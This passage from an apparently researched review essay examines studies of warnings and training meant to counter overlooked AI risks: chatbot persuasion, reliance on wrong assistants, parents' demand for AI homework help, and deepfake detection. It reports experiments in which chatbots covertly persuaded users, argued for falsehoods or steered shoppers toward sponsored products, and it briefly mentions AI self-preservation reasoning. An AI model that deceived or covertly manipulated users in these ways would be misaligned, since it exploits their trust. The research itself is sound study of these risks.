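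The researchers also didn't test beneficial persuasion. Earlier experiments have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a warning that halved that effect would do harm. Political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so the results may not apply to factual beliefs. A person whose view on housing policy shifted half as much may have resisted manipulation or ignored a good point, and the researchers can't tell which from the attitude scale.

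A demand effect may account for some of the result. All participants talked to a persuasive chatbot, but only the warned ones had read a paragraph implying that a sensible person would resist it. The first experiment partly guards against this because its outcome included participants' choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In both experiments, participants answered right after the conversation, so the warning's protection may have faded by the following week.

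Labels may be less effective where the persuasion is commercial. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, largely without their noticing. Disclosure labels like those on shopping sites did not seem enough to reveal the steering. A shopper can see that a product is labelled as sponsored without realising that the chatbot has chosen its arguments to sell it.

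The size of the danger also depends on the setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. Orchinik and Rand's warning has so far been tested only in conversations where the persuasion is concentrated, so there is more of it to resist and it is easier to recognise.

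### Assistants that are always wrong

People might not need warnings if they could learn from experience which assistants to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether they can. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an "advisor", in most cases a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Participants read beforehand that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, so everyone had in effect seen a disclaimer.

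For the first four questions, some participants had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often it changed the participant's mind. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Fifth question | Persuaded, correct answers shown | Persuaded, correct answers never shown |
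|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | One the participant was unsure of | 95% | 90% |
| Always wrong | One the participant was unsure of | 61% | 89% |
| Always right | One the participant knew and felt sure of | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | One the participant knew and felt sure of | 21% | 48% |

The top half of the table comes from two experiments with 123 and 128 students, some of whom had an assistant that was right half the time. The bottom half comes from one experiment with 420 students, about half of whom got only a hint instead of a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned these 420 students to see the correct answers or not, so the bottom half is firmer evidence.

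Participants who saw the correct answers adjusted how often they followed the assistant. Those who never saw them followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). None of the experiments showed people the answers for a while and then stopped, so we can't tell from them whether people stay cautious once feedback ends.

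Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which also used human advisors, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, compared with 50% for the humans. A good track record increased reliance little, and only visible mistakes reduced it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin by trusting a chatbot and lose that trust only when someone shows them its errors.

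Even then, participants' behaviour didn't match their stated attitudes. In the first experiment, the assistant that had been wrong four times still changed the minds of 61% of participants on the fifth question, yet participants afterwards rated its reliability at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. Judging by a survey alone, this group would have seemed healthily sceptical. Participants also couldn't tell whether the assistant was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose, although it had been instructed to mislead them.

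Feedback can also teach people to rely less on an assistant without teaching them to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On the fifth question of the first experiment, assistants arguing for the truth persuaded 76% of people and assistants arguing for a falsehood persuaded 82%, which was not a significant difference. Participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

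People did somewhat better on questions they already felt sure about. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when the listener was 90% confident, and about one point at 50%. Most people consult a chatbot about things they don't know, where this protection is weakest. Self-rated expertise gave no protection, but people who enjoyed effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade.

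In the third row of the table, the assistant argued for a wrong answer against people who had been right and felt sure of it. It persuaded 67% of those who had seen proof of its good record, compared with 38% of those who had not. The researchers had not registered a prediction about this comparison, so it needs repeating. But a real chatbot is far more like the assistant that is usually right than the one that is always wrong. Accurate feedback about it will therefore be mostly positive, and may leave users less prepared for the occasional serious error.

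The experiments differ from ordinary use in other ways. The assistants were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 instructed to defend falsehoods, the participants had no money at stake, and five short conversations are a poor substitute for months of use. Real feedback is also often slower and less clear. While a programmer finds out within seconds that her code doesn't run, someone who takes a chatbot's advice about her diet or her marriage may never learn whether it was good.

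Feedback can fail at several points. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose opinion of the AI doesn't change, people whose opinion changes too little, and people whose opinion changes but who rely on the AI as much as before. The people who took the assistant's advice after four failures, and later rated it 2.5 out of 7, may belong in the last group. If so, more evidence of its failures would probably not help them, but a prompt when they are deciding whether to take its advice might.

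The timing of feedback may also matter. *Verification Learning Theory* cites three experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation that came after they had answered for themselves. The theory holds that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking them themselves, whatever prompts the check. If so, a chatbot that announces its corrections would teach less than one that lets the user look for the mistake first, but this prediction still needs to be tested.

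The closest evidence on what happens when help stops is discouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged items with and without a chatbot that corrected their mistakes. They were much more accurate with its help, but their accuracy on the items they judged alone afterwards fell steadily from the first session to the last. Tiredness at the end of each session may explain part of the decline.

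## Telling parents about risks to learning

Researchers have also tested how students manage once a chatbot's help stops. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a program much like ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the version with hints largely avoided this harm.

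In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) told some parents about the fall in scores. They then measured what the parents believed, what they would pay for AI and whether they wanted a ban. The two main experiments, in spring 2025, included 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds.

### One added sentence

In the first of these experiments, all 993 American parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks "while it is being used". A randomly chosen 482 also read that high-school students with access to GPT had scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without AI. These parents then read a short explanation that students may rely on the AI and get less practice at solving problems themselves. The researchers had rounded the 17% up to "nearly 20%" and left out the version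 with hints.

Before reading any of this, parents guessed how much GPT had raised or lowered the Turkish students' scores. Afterwards they guessed its effect on critical thinking in a different experiment with undergraduates. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents earned $1 for a guess within two percentage points of the right answer. The bonus gave them a reason to say what they really expected.

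At first, both groups expected on average that AI had raised scores. By the standard of the Turkish experiment, they had overlooked a risk. In the second guess, the comparison group still expected a gain, but parents who had read the added sentence expected a loss. The sentence lowered their guesses by 15.8 percentage points (0.43 SD) relative to the comparison group.

The shift of 0.43 SD shows that parents absorbed the warning, but it is less clear that they became better at predicting what AI does to learning. Their second guess was about an experiment with 125 students in Ghana, reported in *ChatGPT effects on cognitive skills of undergraduate students* (Essel, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2024). The ChatGPT group finished with higher critical-thinking scores than the comparison group, 39.2 against 30.6, though it had also started higher. Parents who reasoned from mathematics to critical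 thinking made a sensible guess, but it took them further from the answer that would have earned the dollar.

### Why it pays to state a true price

Because people often say they would buy something and then don't, Bursztyn and colleagues used a purchase procedure that rewards honesty. They offered parents a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, a premium chatbot plan, worth $60 and intended for their teenager's schoolwork. Each parent stated the most money they would give up for it, and a computer then drew a random cash bonus. The parent got the subscription if their stated price was above the bonus, and the cash otherwise. One in 100 participants actually received their prize.

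Suppose a mother values the subscription at $25. The table shows what she would get if she stated that price, a lower one, or a higher one.

| Random bonus | She states $15 | She states $25 | She states $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $18 in cash | Subscription, worth $25 to her | Subscription, worth $25 to her |
| $32 | $32 in cash | $32 in cash | Subscription, worth $25 to her |

She loses $7 if she states $15 and the bonus is $18, or if she states $40 and the bonus is $32. She can't get a bargain by understating, because she gives up the random bonus, not the price she named. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when people do best by answering honestly.

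The procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly only if they understand it. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott gave people a card that they could exchange for $2, and some stated a different value because they had misread the rules. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated this result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. People who make this mistake are probably treating the procedure as an ordinary auction, in which the winner pays their own bid.

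Bursztyn and colleagues let parents continue only if they answered a comprehension question correctly, and about half did. But to answer correctly, parents only had to know that stating a higher price made getting the subscription more likely, which is also true in an ordinary auction. Some parents may therefore have understated what they would pay. This would distort the average more than the difference between randomly assigned groups, since both groups presumably contained such parents.

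Each parent stated a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told them that only the price for the scenario closest to the truth would count. AI use in the survey was above 70% in every region but one, so the price for the 20% scenario had almost no chance of counting. Parents didn't know this, and thought all four scenarios fairly likely.

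### Beliefs moved but the price did not

The comparison group would pay $22.88 on average. Parents who had read the sentence about the fall in test scores would pay $0.36 less, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.747). The margin of error runs from $2.55 less to $1.83 more, so the sentence is unlikely to have lowered the amount parents would pay by more than about 11%.

Other children's use of AI mattered far more. The price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer use, so it was about $11, or more than 60%, higher in the 80% scenario than in the 20% scenario. It rose just as steeply among parents who had read the warning.

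The warning did change what parents wanted for everyone. Among the warned parents, 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI and that all learned as they used to, compared with 44% of the others. A demand effect may account for some of this gap, because the warned parents had just read a reason to want a ban and gave up nothing by saying they wanted one. A demand effect is less likely to have influenced the price parents stated, since a parent who understated it could miss out on a subscription she wanted.

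### A race between two families

Bursztyn and colleagues explain these results as a rat race. Parents care about how their child compares with classmates now and what the child will be able to do later, and these concerns can conflict. Suppose there are two families, each with one child, and using AI lowers a child's long-term learning by 3 points. If only one child uses it, that child gains 5 points from pulling ahead at school, and the other loses 7 from being left behind. If both use it, neither pulls ahead.

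| | Family B avoids AI | Family B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Family A avoids AI | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +2 |
| Family A uses AI | A: +2, B: −7 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Family A does better by using AI whether Family B abstains (+2 instead of 0) or uses it too (−3 instead of −7). Family B faces the same choice, so both use AI and end up at −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get under a common ban. AI is also worth more to Family A when Family B uses it (4 points instead of 2), so the price a parent puts on AI should rise as more peers use it.

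Now suppose both families learn that using AI does 4 points of long-term harm. They still use it, because a family that uses it ends up at −4, while one that abstains alone ends up at −7. A ban would now save each family 4 points instead of 3. Both results match the experiment. But the advantage of using AI when the other family does has fallen from 4 points to 3, so each parent should be willing to pay less. In the experiment, the amount parents would pay hardly changed.

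To account for this, the formal model in the earlier version of the paper assumes that a child's skills are worth more when other children are skilled too. If AI weakens everyone's skills, a parent then loses less by letting her own child's skills slip. This could cancel the first effect, but the researchers measured neither. A parent may also have doubted that the Turkish result applied to her child, or wanted the subscription for something other than homework.

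The parents' explanations give some support to the idea of a rat race. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 458 parents who would prefer a ban why their teenager used AI. About 20% gave answers that the researchers classed as social pressure, such as "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers". Every other type of answer was below 13%. Some parents allowed only limited use, and others said they had no control over it.

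The researchers consider 20% a lower bound, but they counted the answer that AI is now so common that a teenager ought to learn it. That answer may have more to do with a future job than with classmates.

### Warnings that did lower demand

The other main experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, was almost the same except that nobody read about AI's benefits. Here the warning worked. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' earlier version, it lowered the average price by $4.22, or about 19%, and reduced the effect of other children's use from $2.09 to $1.41 for every ten percentage points.

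Going by these figures, the warning cut the price by about $2 when 20% of peers used AI and by about $6 when 80% did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if peer pressure weakened the warning's effect. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody has mentioned the benefits. That is plausible, but the two experiments also sampled different countries, which may explain the different results.

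The published paper describes the effect of risk information on demand as "relatively muted" and puts the figures for this experiment in an appendix. In ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from a research group involved in the study, co-author Christopher Roth says that risk information "does not affect their individual willingness to pay". That is true only of the experiment in which parents also read about the benefits. That experiment may still be the more realistic one, since parents hear plenty about the benefits from companies and some schools.

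A later experiment tested a stronger warning. Besides the test result, parents read a summary of a policy report which concluded from a wide range of research that AI's risks in education may outweigh its benefits. This lowered the average price even though the parents had also read about the benefits. Information can therefore reduce demand if it is strong enough or is presented without claims about AI's benefits. But none of the warnings removed the pressure from other families, and even with the stronger one the price rose strongly with peer use.

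### Other explanations for the peer effect

A parent who fills in four boxes marked 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% can guess that the researchers expect four different prices. To check whether this affected the answers, Bursztyn and colleagues showed 186 new parents only one scenario each. Those who saw 20% would pay $17.98 on average, and those who saw 80% would pay $26.02. This $8 gap is somewhat smaller than the original $11, but these parents had no other percentage to compare theirs with. Another 410 parents saw one scenario each, with or without the warning. Higher peer use again raised the price parents would pay, and the warning again had almost no effect.

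The study found little evidence that parents pay more for a popular product because they take its popularity as a sign of quality, which economists call social learning. If social learning explained the results, parents who heard that AI was popular should have rated it more highly and been less keen to ban it. The researchers told some of 674 American parents that 40% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI, and told the rest that 80% did. The higher figure raised parents' rating of Claude Pro by only 0.18 points out of 10 and lowered support for a ban by 3 percentage points, and both differences could be due to chance. It did not significantly change how important parents thought AI literacy or quantitative reasoning would be for their child.

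The effect also appears with other AI tools. In an experiment with 202 parents, the price rose with peer use for both Khanmigo, an AI tutor that guides students through problems, and Photomath, an app that solves them. More parents supported a ban on AI maths solvers (56%) than on structured tutors (39%). This looks more like discernment than a general wish to be rid of AI, and it fits the Turkish finding that hints did less harm than answers.

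### Who took part

All the parents came from Prolific, a paid survey website, and lived in English-speaking countries. In the first experiment, 94.5% said their teenager used AI tools. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and Sidoti, 2026) reports a Pew survey that asked 1,458 American parents of teenagers a similar question. Only 51% said their teenager used chatbots, and over a quarter were unsure, according to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots*. Parents who know less about AI might respond more to a warning, or feel less pressure to keep up. Excluding the half who failed the comprehension question made the sample even less typical.

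The price also measures only the demand for AI beyond the free chatbots that most families could already use. A father who would pay nothing for the premium plan might still let his daughter write her essays with a free chatbot. The researchers couldn't ensure that the teenager, rather than the parent, would use the subscription, and they didn't follow families to see whether the warning changed how anyone did homework.

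### Informed use and common rules

Both families in the invented example know exactly how much AI harms their children's learning, and both still use it, so continued use doesn't prove risk-blindness. The nurse who pastes in a patient's notes may have forgotten a risk she knows about, but a parent whose child competes with children who use AI can be fully aware of the risk and still decide that abstaining alone would be worse. If a campaign were measured only by subscriptions, that parent would count as a failure. Also asking her what rules she wants might show that she had understood the warning.

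A parent may also be wrong about how far her child would fall behind without AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor. Students' gains were similar to those from practising on the same company's exercises without AI, perhaps because students rarely used the tutor for real discussion of the mathematics. If other tools give as small an advantage, telling parents so might ease the pressure more than another warning about harm would, though Bursztyn and colleagues didn't test that message.

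They recommend collective measures, such as schools adopting structured tutors together or parents agreeing to opt out together. Parents' support for these measures depends on the wording of the question. Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, reports that 56% of 2,000 American parents polled wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely. National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) claims that parents don't want bans, but the figures it gives for this are about screens, not AI. It also found that 85% of parents wanted schools to teach AI safety, but parents can want both this and a ban.

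Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that in September 2026, New York City blocked AI for about 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles suspended its use on school devices for the school year. It also reports critics' warnings that such bans take useful tools from pupils with special needs or those learning English. Both districts had banned ChatGPT around the end of 2022, and Tech Policy Press' *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026) describes how they moved away from those bans within a year. A rule about school devices doesn't apply at home, where a child with a $60 subscription can still get ahead on homework. To end this competition, schools would have to extend their rules to homework or base more of each pupil's marks on work done in class.

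## Comparing what was measured and how long it lasted

The warning about lower test scores changed what parents believed about AI and which rules they wanted, but in the first experiment it hardly changed what they would pay for a subscription. Whether the warning seemed to work therefore depended on which outcome a researcher measured. Most tests of interventions against risk-blindness measure only one or two outcomes, usually within an hour, so comparing their results requires checking what each test measured and when.

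### From awareness to behaviour

The possible outcomes form a rough ladder. Awareness is at the bottom, and a nurse who uses a chatbot has it if she knows that the company behind it may store what she types. Concern means she also thinks this is likely or serious. Discernment means she can tell a note that is safe to paste from one that isn't. A policy preference is a view about what hospitals or governments should require. Behaviour, which here means what she pastes, is at the top because it puts the patient at risk.

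The table compares twelve tests, with at least one for each of the seven kinds of intervention.

| Study | Target risk | Audience and sample | Design | Comparison group | Outcomes | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and colleagues | AI in general | 513 people in Germany | Two kinds of text | Readers of the other text | Aversion to AI, intention to use it | No follow-up reported |
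| Hadi Nezhad and colleagues | Private data sent to chatbots | 10 US students | Same people without, then with, a panel | None | Data sent, knowledge of privacy | At least a week, for knowledge only |
| Radway and colleagues | What apps can infer from a phone | 465 US adults | Before and after | None | Comfort with sharing data | Same session |
| Bogucka and colleagues | Facial recognition | 140 US adults | Randomised | Users of a standard dashboard | Self-rated understanding | Same session |
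| Ward and Noetel | Several AI harms | 1,794 adults in three countries | Before and after, two versions of each story | Readers of statistics | Concern | Same session |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Three randomised experiments | People who read no headlines | Perceived capability, likelihood and impact | Same session |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction | 89 people at a Harvard lecture | Before and after | None | Estimated probability, confidence, priority | Same evening |
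| Battiston and colleagues | Lost jobs | 11,418 people in three countries | Randomised | People who read no statement | Policy views, petition signatures | About two months, for policy views only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Bad health advice | 500 US adults | Four versions of risk cards | People who saw only the usual disclaimer | Trust, confidence, preferred source | Same session |
| Orchinik and Rand | Political persuasion by chatbots | 3,208 Americans | Two randomised experiments | People who saw no warning | Change of attitude, choice of charity | Right after the chat |
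| Jones and colleagues | Wrong answers | 420 students in one of four experiments | Randomised | People who never saw the correct answers | How often wrong advice persuaded them | Same session |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Lost learning | 1,992 parents | Two randomised experiments | Parents who read no warning | Beliefs, price, support for a ban | Same session |

Bogucka and colleagues tested their Atlas of facial recognition only for awareness, which people rated themselves. Five of the tests measured nothing beyond concern, if lower trust and less comfort count as concern: the phone app, the victims' stories, the extinction headlines, the Harvard lecture and the health cards. Said and colleagues also measured nothing beyond concern, although their texts made people less averse to AI. Jones and colleagues measured discernment, because their questions had right answers. Orchinik and Rand did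 not quite measure it, since every chatbot in their experiments was meant to persuade. The studies of jobs and of parents measured policy preferences and also offered people a real choice, a petition or a purchase. Only Hadi Nezhad and colleagues observed the risky behavior itself, in ten people.

People don't have to go through these stages in order. The student who removed names only because the privacy panel made it easy changed their behaviour without being concerned. The people who followed an assistant that was always wrong, and later rated it unreliable, were concerned but hadn't changed their behaviour. A study that measures concern but not behaviour therefore can't show what its participants would do later.

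An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register trials, describes a larger experiment with the same limit. The researchers plan to measure intentions and preferences, and the entry mentions no later survey. They plan to assign 3,000 to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, to a control group or to one of six short lessons on subjects such as privacy, algorithmic bias and lost jobs. Because the lessons cover different risks, the results could show whether a lesson about privacy makes people careful about privacy alone or wary of AI in general.

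### Measuring misjudgement instead of worry

A rise in concern can make someone's judgement worse. Suppose a woman guesses how many times in 100 cases each of three things happens. The table shows her guesses at the start, after an alarming film that raises each guess by 15, and after a good lesson. All the figures are invented.

| Risk | Actual rate | First guess | After the film | After the lesson |
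|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's medical answer is seriously wrong | 30 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| An app sells what its users type | 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| A phone secretly records conversations | 1 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Average guess | | 13.3 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Average error | | 13 | 18 | 3 |

The average error is (1/*k*) × Σ|*g* − *r*|, where *k* is the number of risks, *g* is her guess and *r* is the actual rate. The lesson cut her error from 13 to 3 but did not change her average guess, so a survey of overall worry would show no effect. The film made her less accurate, but on the same survey it would look like a success. Both raised her guess for the first risk from 10 to 25, so a questionnaire about that risk alone could not distinguish them. Researchers need to include risks that people overestimate and risks that are trivial.

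Researchers also need to state the reference, *r*, before they see the answers. If *r* exists, they can pay people for answers close to it, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. There is no agreed figure for extinction, but researchers could still test whether people have understood an argument, whichever way their estimates moved. For instance, they could ask people to explain why almost any goal might give an AI system a reason to stay switched on, and then to give the best objection.

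Another approach is to measure a habit of thought that leads to mistakes in both directions, such as confirmation bias. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested whether people looked for evidence that could prove them wrong. The participants were 71 people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and 118 students of risk. Confirmation bias fell in both groups after 40 minutes of training, which included a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The study had no untrained group, so practice with the questions may explain some of the fall. Participants also rated how biased they were compared with others, and these ratings did not correlate with their measured bias, so asking people whether a course has improved their judgement is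 a poor substitute for testing it.

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings produced with AI, suit this kind of test because every picture is either real or fake. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people to spot fake faces from one of five image generators. Some watched a general video about the flaws of all five, such as mismatched earrings and skin without pores, and others watched a shorter video about the one generator they would face. Among those who judged single faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the specific training raised overall accuracy from 89% to 97%, but the general training lowered it from 88% to 81% because people began to call real photographs fake. Counting only the fakes that people caught would not have revealed this harm.

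Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) also tested 1,200 Americans on both real and fake images, in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. People who read tips with example images recognised 74.3% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% in an untrained group. They recognised 80.0% of the real images, compared with 84.0% in the untrained group. This four-point drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows a drop of up to nine points, so the abstract's claim that the training worked "while maintaining trust in real images" is too strong. If half the images were real and half fake, overall accuracy would rise by 4.5 points, compared with 13 points for fakes alone.

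Explaining how image generators work did not significantly help people recognise fake images, which is further evidence that people can understand how AI works without knowing how it fails.

Recorded behaviour is better evidence than stated intention, and it is less open to demand effects. The study of jobs showed a gap between promised and actual signatures. Giving the comparison group something similar to read also helps protect against demand effects, because both groups then spend the same time on a related subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* adds a further check.

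*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. An extra group read "Doomsday" articles about severe risks to society. If those articles changed nothing, a null result for the human-like wording would mean little, because the survey might be unable to detect any change. However, the articles make it easy to guess what the researchers are studying, so a shift in that group could be a demand effect.

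Studies need to ask about side effects separately. Guo and colleagues asked people after each test how stressed they had felt during it, and the averages barely changed. But someone can feel calm while sorting faces and still distrust every photograph she sees afterward. To detect resignation, a researcher could ask people whether they can do anything about a risk and, separately, whether a government could. If their estimates of the risk improve but they become less likely to say yes to either question, the intervention has reduced risk-blindness but increased resignation.

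### Which AI studies looked again

Few researchers have followed up with their participants. Battiston and colleagues did so after about two months, by which time the effect on policy views had disappeared. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues followed up after at least a week, but tested only the students' knowledge, not their behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested school pupils two days after a workshop on using chatbots for science problems, and those who had attended regulated their use of the chatbot better than those who had not. Attendance depended on the school's timetable rather than random assignment, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start.

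The two deepfake studies retested people after longer delays, and their results seem to conflict. Geissler and colleagues tested people again after two weeks with new images. Those who had seen the illustrated tips recognised 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group. The gap had shrunk from 13 points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Guo and colleagues retested 342 people after five months and found no significant decline in any of 20 comparisons.

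The five-month result is weaker than it looks. All the participants had received training, so nobody knows how an untrained group would have done on a later attempt. The main test reused pictures from the end of the first session, which some people may have remembered. Guo and colleagues added 20 new pictures per person, and the results looked similar, but the new pictures were not matched to the old ones for difficulty. Each of the 20 comparisons also included only about 34 people, too few to rule out a moderate decline. The effect of the training may well have lasted, since people practised on examples and learned particular clues, but the study can't show how much of it did.

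Most of the other tests in the table ended with the first session, so for most interventions against AI risk-blindness, there is no evidence on whether any effect lasts a week.

### Evidence from rumours and conspiracy theories

Research on misinformation has followed people for longer. But it can only suggest what to expect here, because none of it concerns the risks of AI, and correcting a false claim differs from drawing attention to a neglected danger.

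*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 American election. Prebunking means rebutting a false claim before people meet it. Some voters read or discussed a rebuttal of rumours about illegal voting or faulty voter rolls, while others got neutral material. Everyone then read articles that spread the rumours. The rebuttal lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 immediately afterwards, and by 0.20 points one to three weeks later, after the election. About three-fifths of the effect remained, though the margins of error overlap, so the true loss is uncertain.

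The rebuttal also raised trust in the national election by 0.16 points, but after the vote the difference was only 0.08 points and could have been due to chance. By then Republicans had won, and their trust had risen by about a point, several times the size of the original effect.

Conversations with an AI model have had more durable results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20%. In the experiment with follow-ups, it had not changed significantly ten days or two months after the conversation. Both findings held after Costello and colleagues corrected the sample sizes in September 2026, to 748 and 1,346 people in the two experiments.

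It is unclear why this effect lasted. A person who has stopped believing her best evidence for the theory may keep doubting it even if she forgets the conversation. But a nurse who has learned that chatbots store data has to remember this when she is about to paste something into one. If this explanation is right, an AI dialogue might permanently correct a mistaken belief about AI and still do little about a risk that people know about but overlook.

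*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on how the effects fade. It reports five experiments with 11,759 people, testing texts, a game and videos that warned people about misleading claims or techniques and showed how to answer them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

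| Intervention | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a repeat at 8–9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The text lost half its effect in eight days. At a constant rate of loss, only about 0.07 would have remained after 29 days, but 0.28 remained. Most of the forgetting seems to happen early, so an effect measured in the first half-hour may greatly overstate what people retain, while one measured in the second week may be a fair estimate of what remains in the fourth.

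### Forgetting, competing messages and habituation

Maertens and colleagues also tested two reminders, shown nine days after the video. Some people watched a clip that repeated how to spot manipulative language but left out the warning about danger, while others watched a clip that repeated only the warning. After 29 days the effect was 0.44 SD with the method reminder, 0.26 with the danger reminder and 0.23 with no reminder. The danger reminder did not make people more motivated to protect themselves. For the nurse, these results would favour a reminder of which details identify a patient over a poster about the harm a data leak can do.

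The researchers attribute lasting effects mainly to memory, and people who remembered more did resist misinformation better. But memory doesn't easily explain why rewatching the original video left the effect at 0.25, since it improved memory at least as much as the clip about the method did. Perhaps people paid less attention to a video they recognised, or the shorter reminder made the method easier to apply. Quizzes seemed to help too, which suggests that having to recall a lesson strengthens it.

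A lesson can also stop working because AI has changed. Guo and colleagues taught people to look for skin that is too smooth, but developers keep removing such flaws. Someone who remembers the lesson perfectly may then trust a fake because its skin has pores, and repeating the lesson would make this worse. Anyone who teaches people to spot AI's failures has to keep checking which failures are still common.

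Competing messages are a different problem, because people may remember a warning but give it less weight after hearing something else. In Linegar and colleagues' study, the election had this effect on trust. For AI, the competing message could be an advertisement, a colleague's praise or a year of using a chatbot without trouble. Repeating the warning may help counter these messages, and so may prebunking, which answers the likely reply in advance. For example, a hospital could tell staff that most of the chatbot's summaries will be good, which is why they may miss a bad one.

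However, people respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequence, an effect called habituation. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and shows a warning under each. Ninety-five of the warnings are false alarms, so a user who learns to ignore them will usually be right. If a program instead put warnings under only ten answers and caught four of the five errors, four in ten warnings would be useful. But the fifth error would now look safe, much as students with the privacy panel did nothing about the bank details it had failed to flag.

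A reminder shown during use also compensates for forgetting, but only with risks that a program can detect. For other risks the nurse needs a skill, and practice with feedback seems the obvious way to build it. The kind of feedback probably matters. Geissler and colleagues had one group judge ten images and told them after each whether they were right, without explaining the clue. The group then recognised 60.0% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the untrained group. Guo and colleagues explained every answer in their practice questions, and most groups improved, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the explanations made the difference. A hospital could regularly give staff practice summaries with a planted error and show them afterwards what they had missed. This would also keep errors frequent enough to be worth looking for.

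### How many people a follow-up needs

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether such practice helps nurses catch errors, and whether the benefit lasts for three months. It assigns nurses at random to the practice or to an ordinary computer course of the same length. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists.

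If the practice has an effect of 0.45 SD at first, the hospital needs 15.7 / 0.45² ≈ 78 nurses in each group. If the effect halves to 0.225 by the follow-up, it needs about 310, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If 30% of the nurses drop out in between, it has to recruit 310 / 0.7 ≈ 443 in each group, or 886 altogether.

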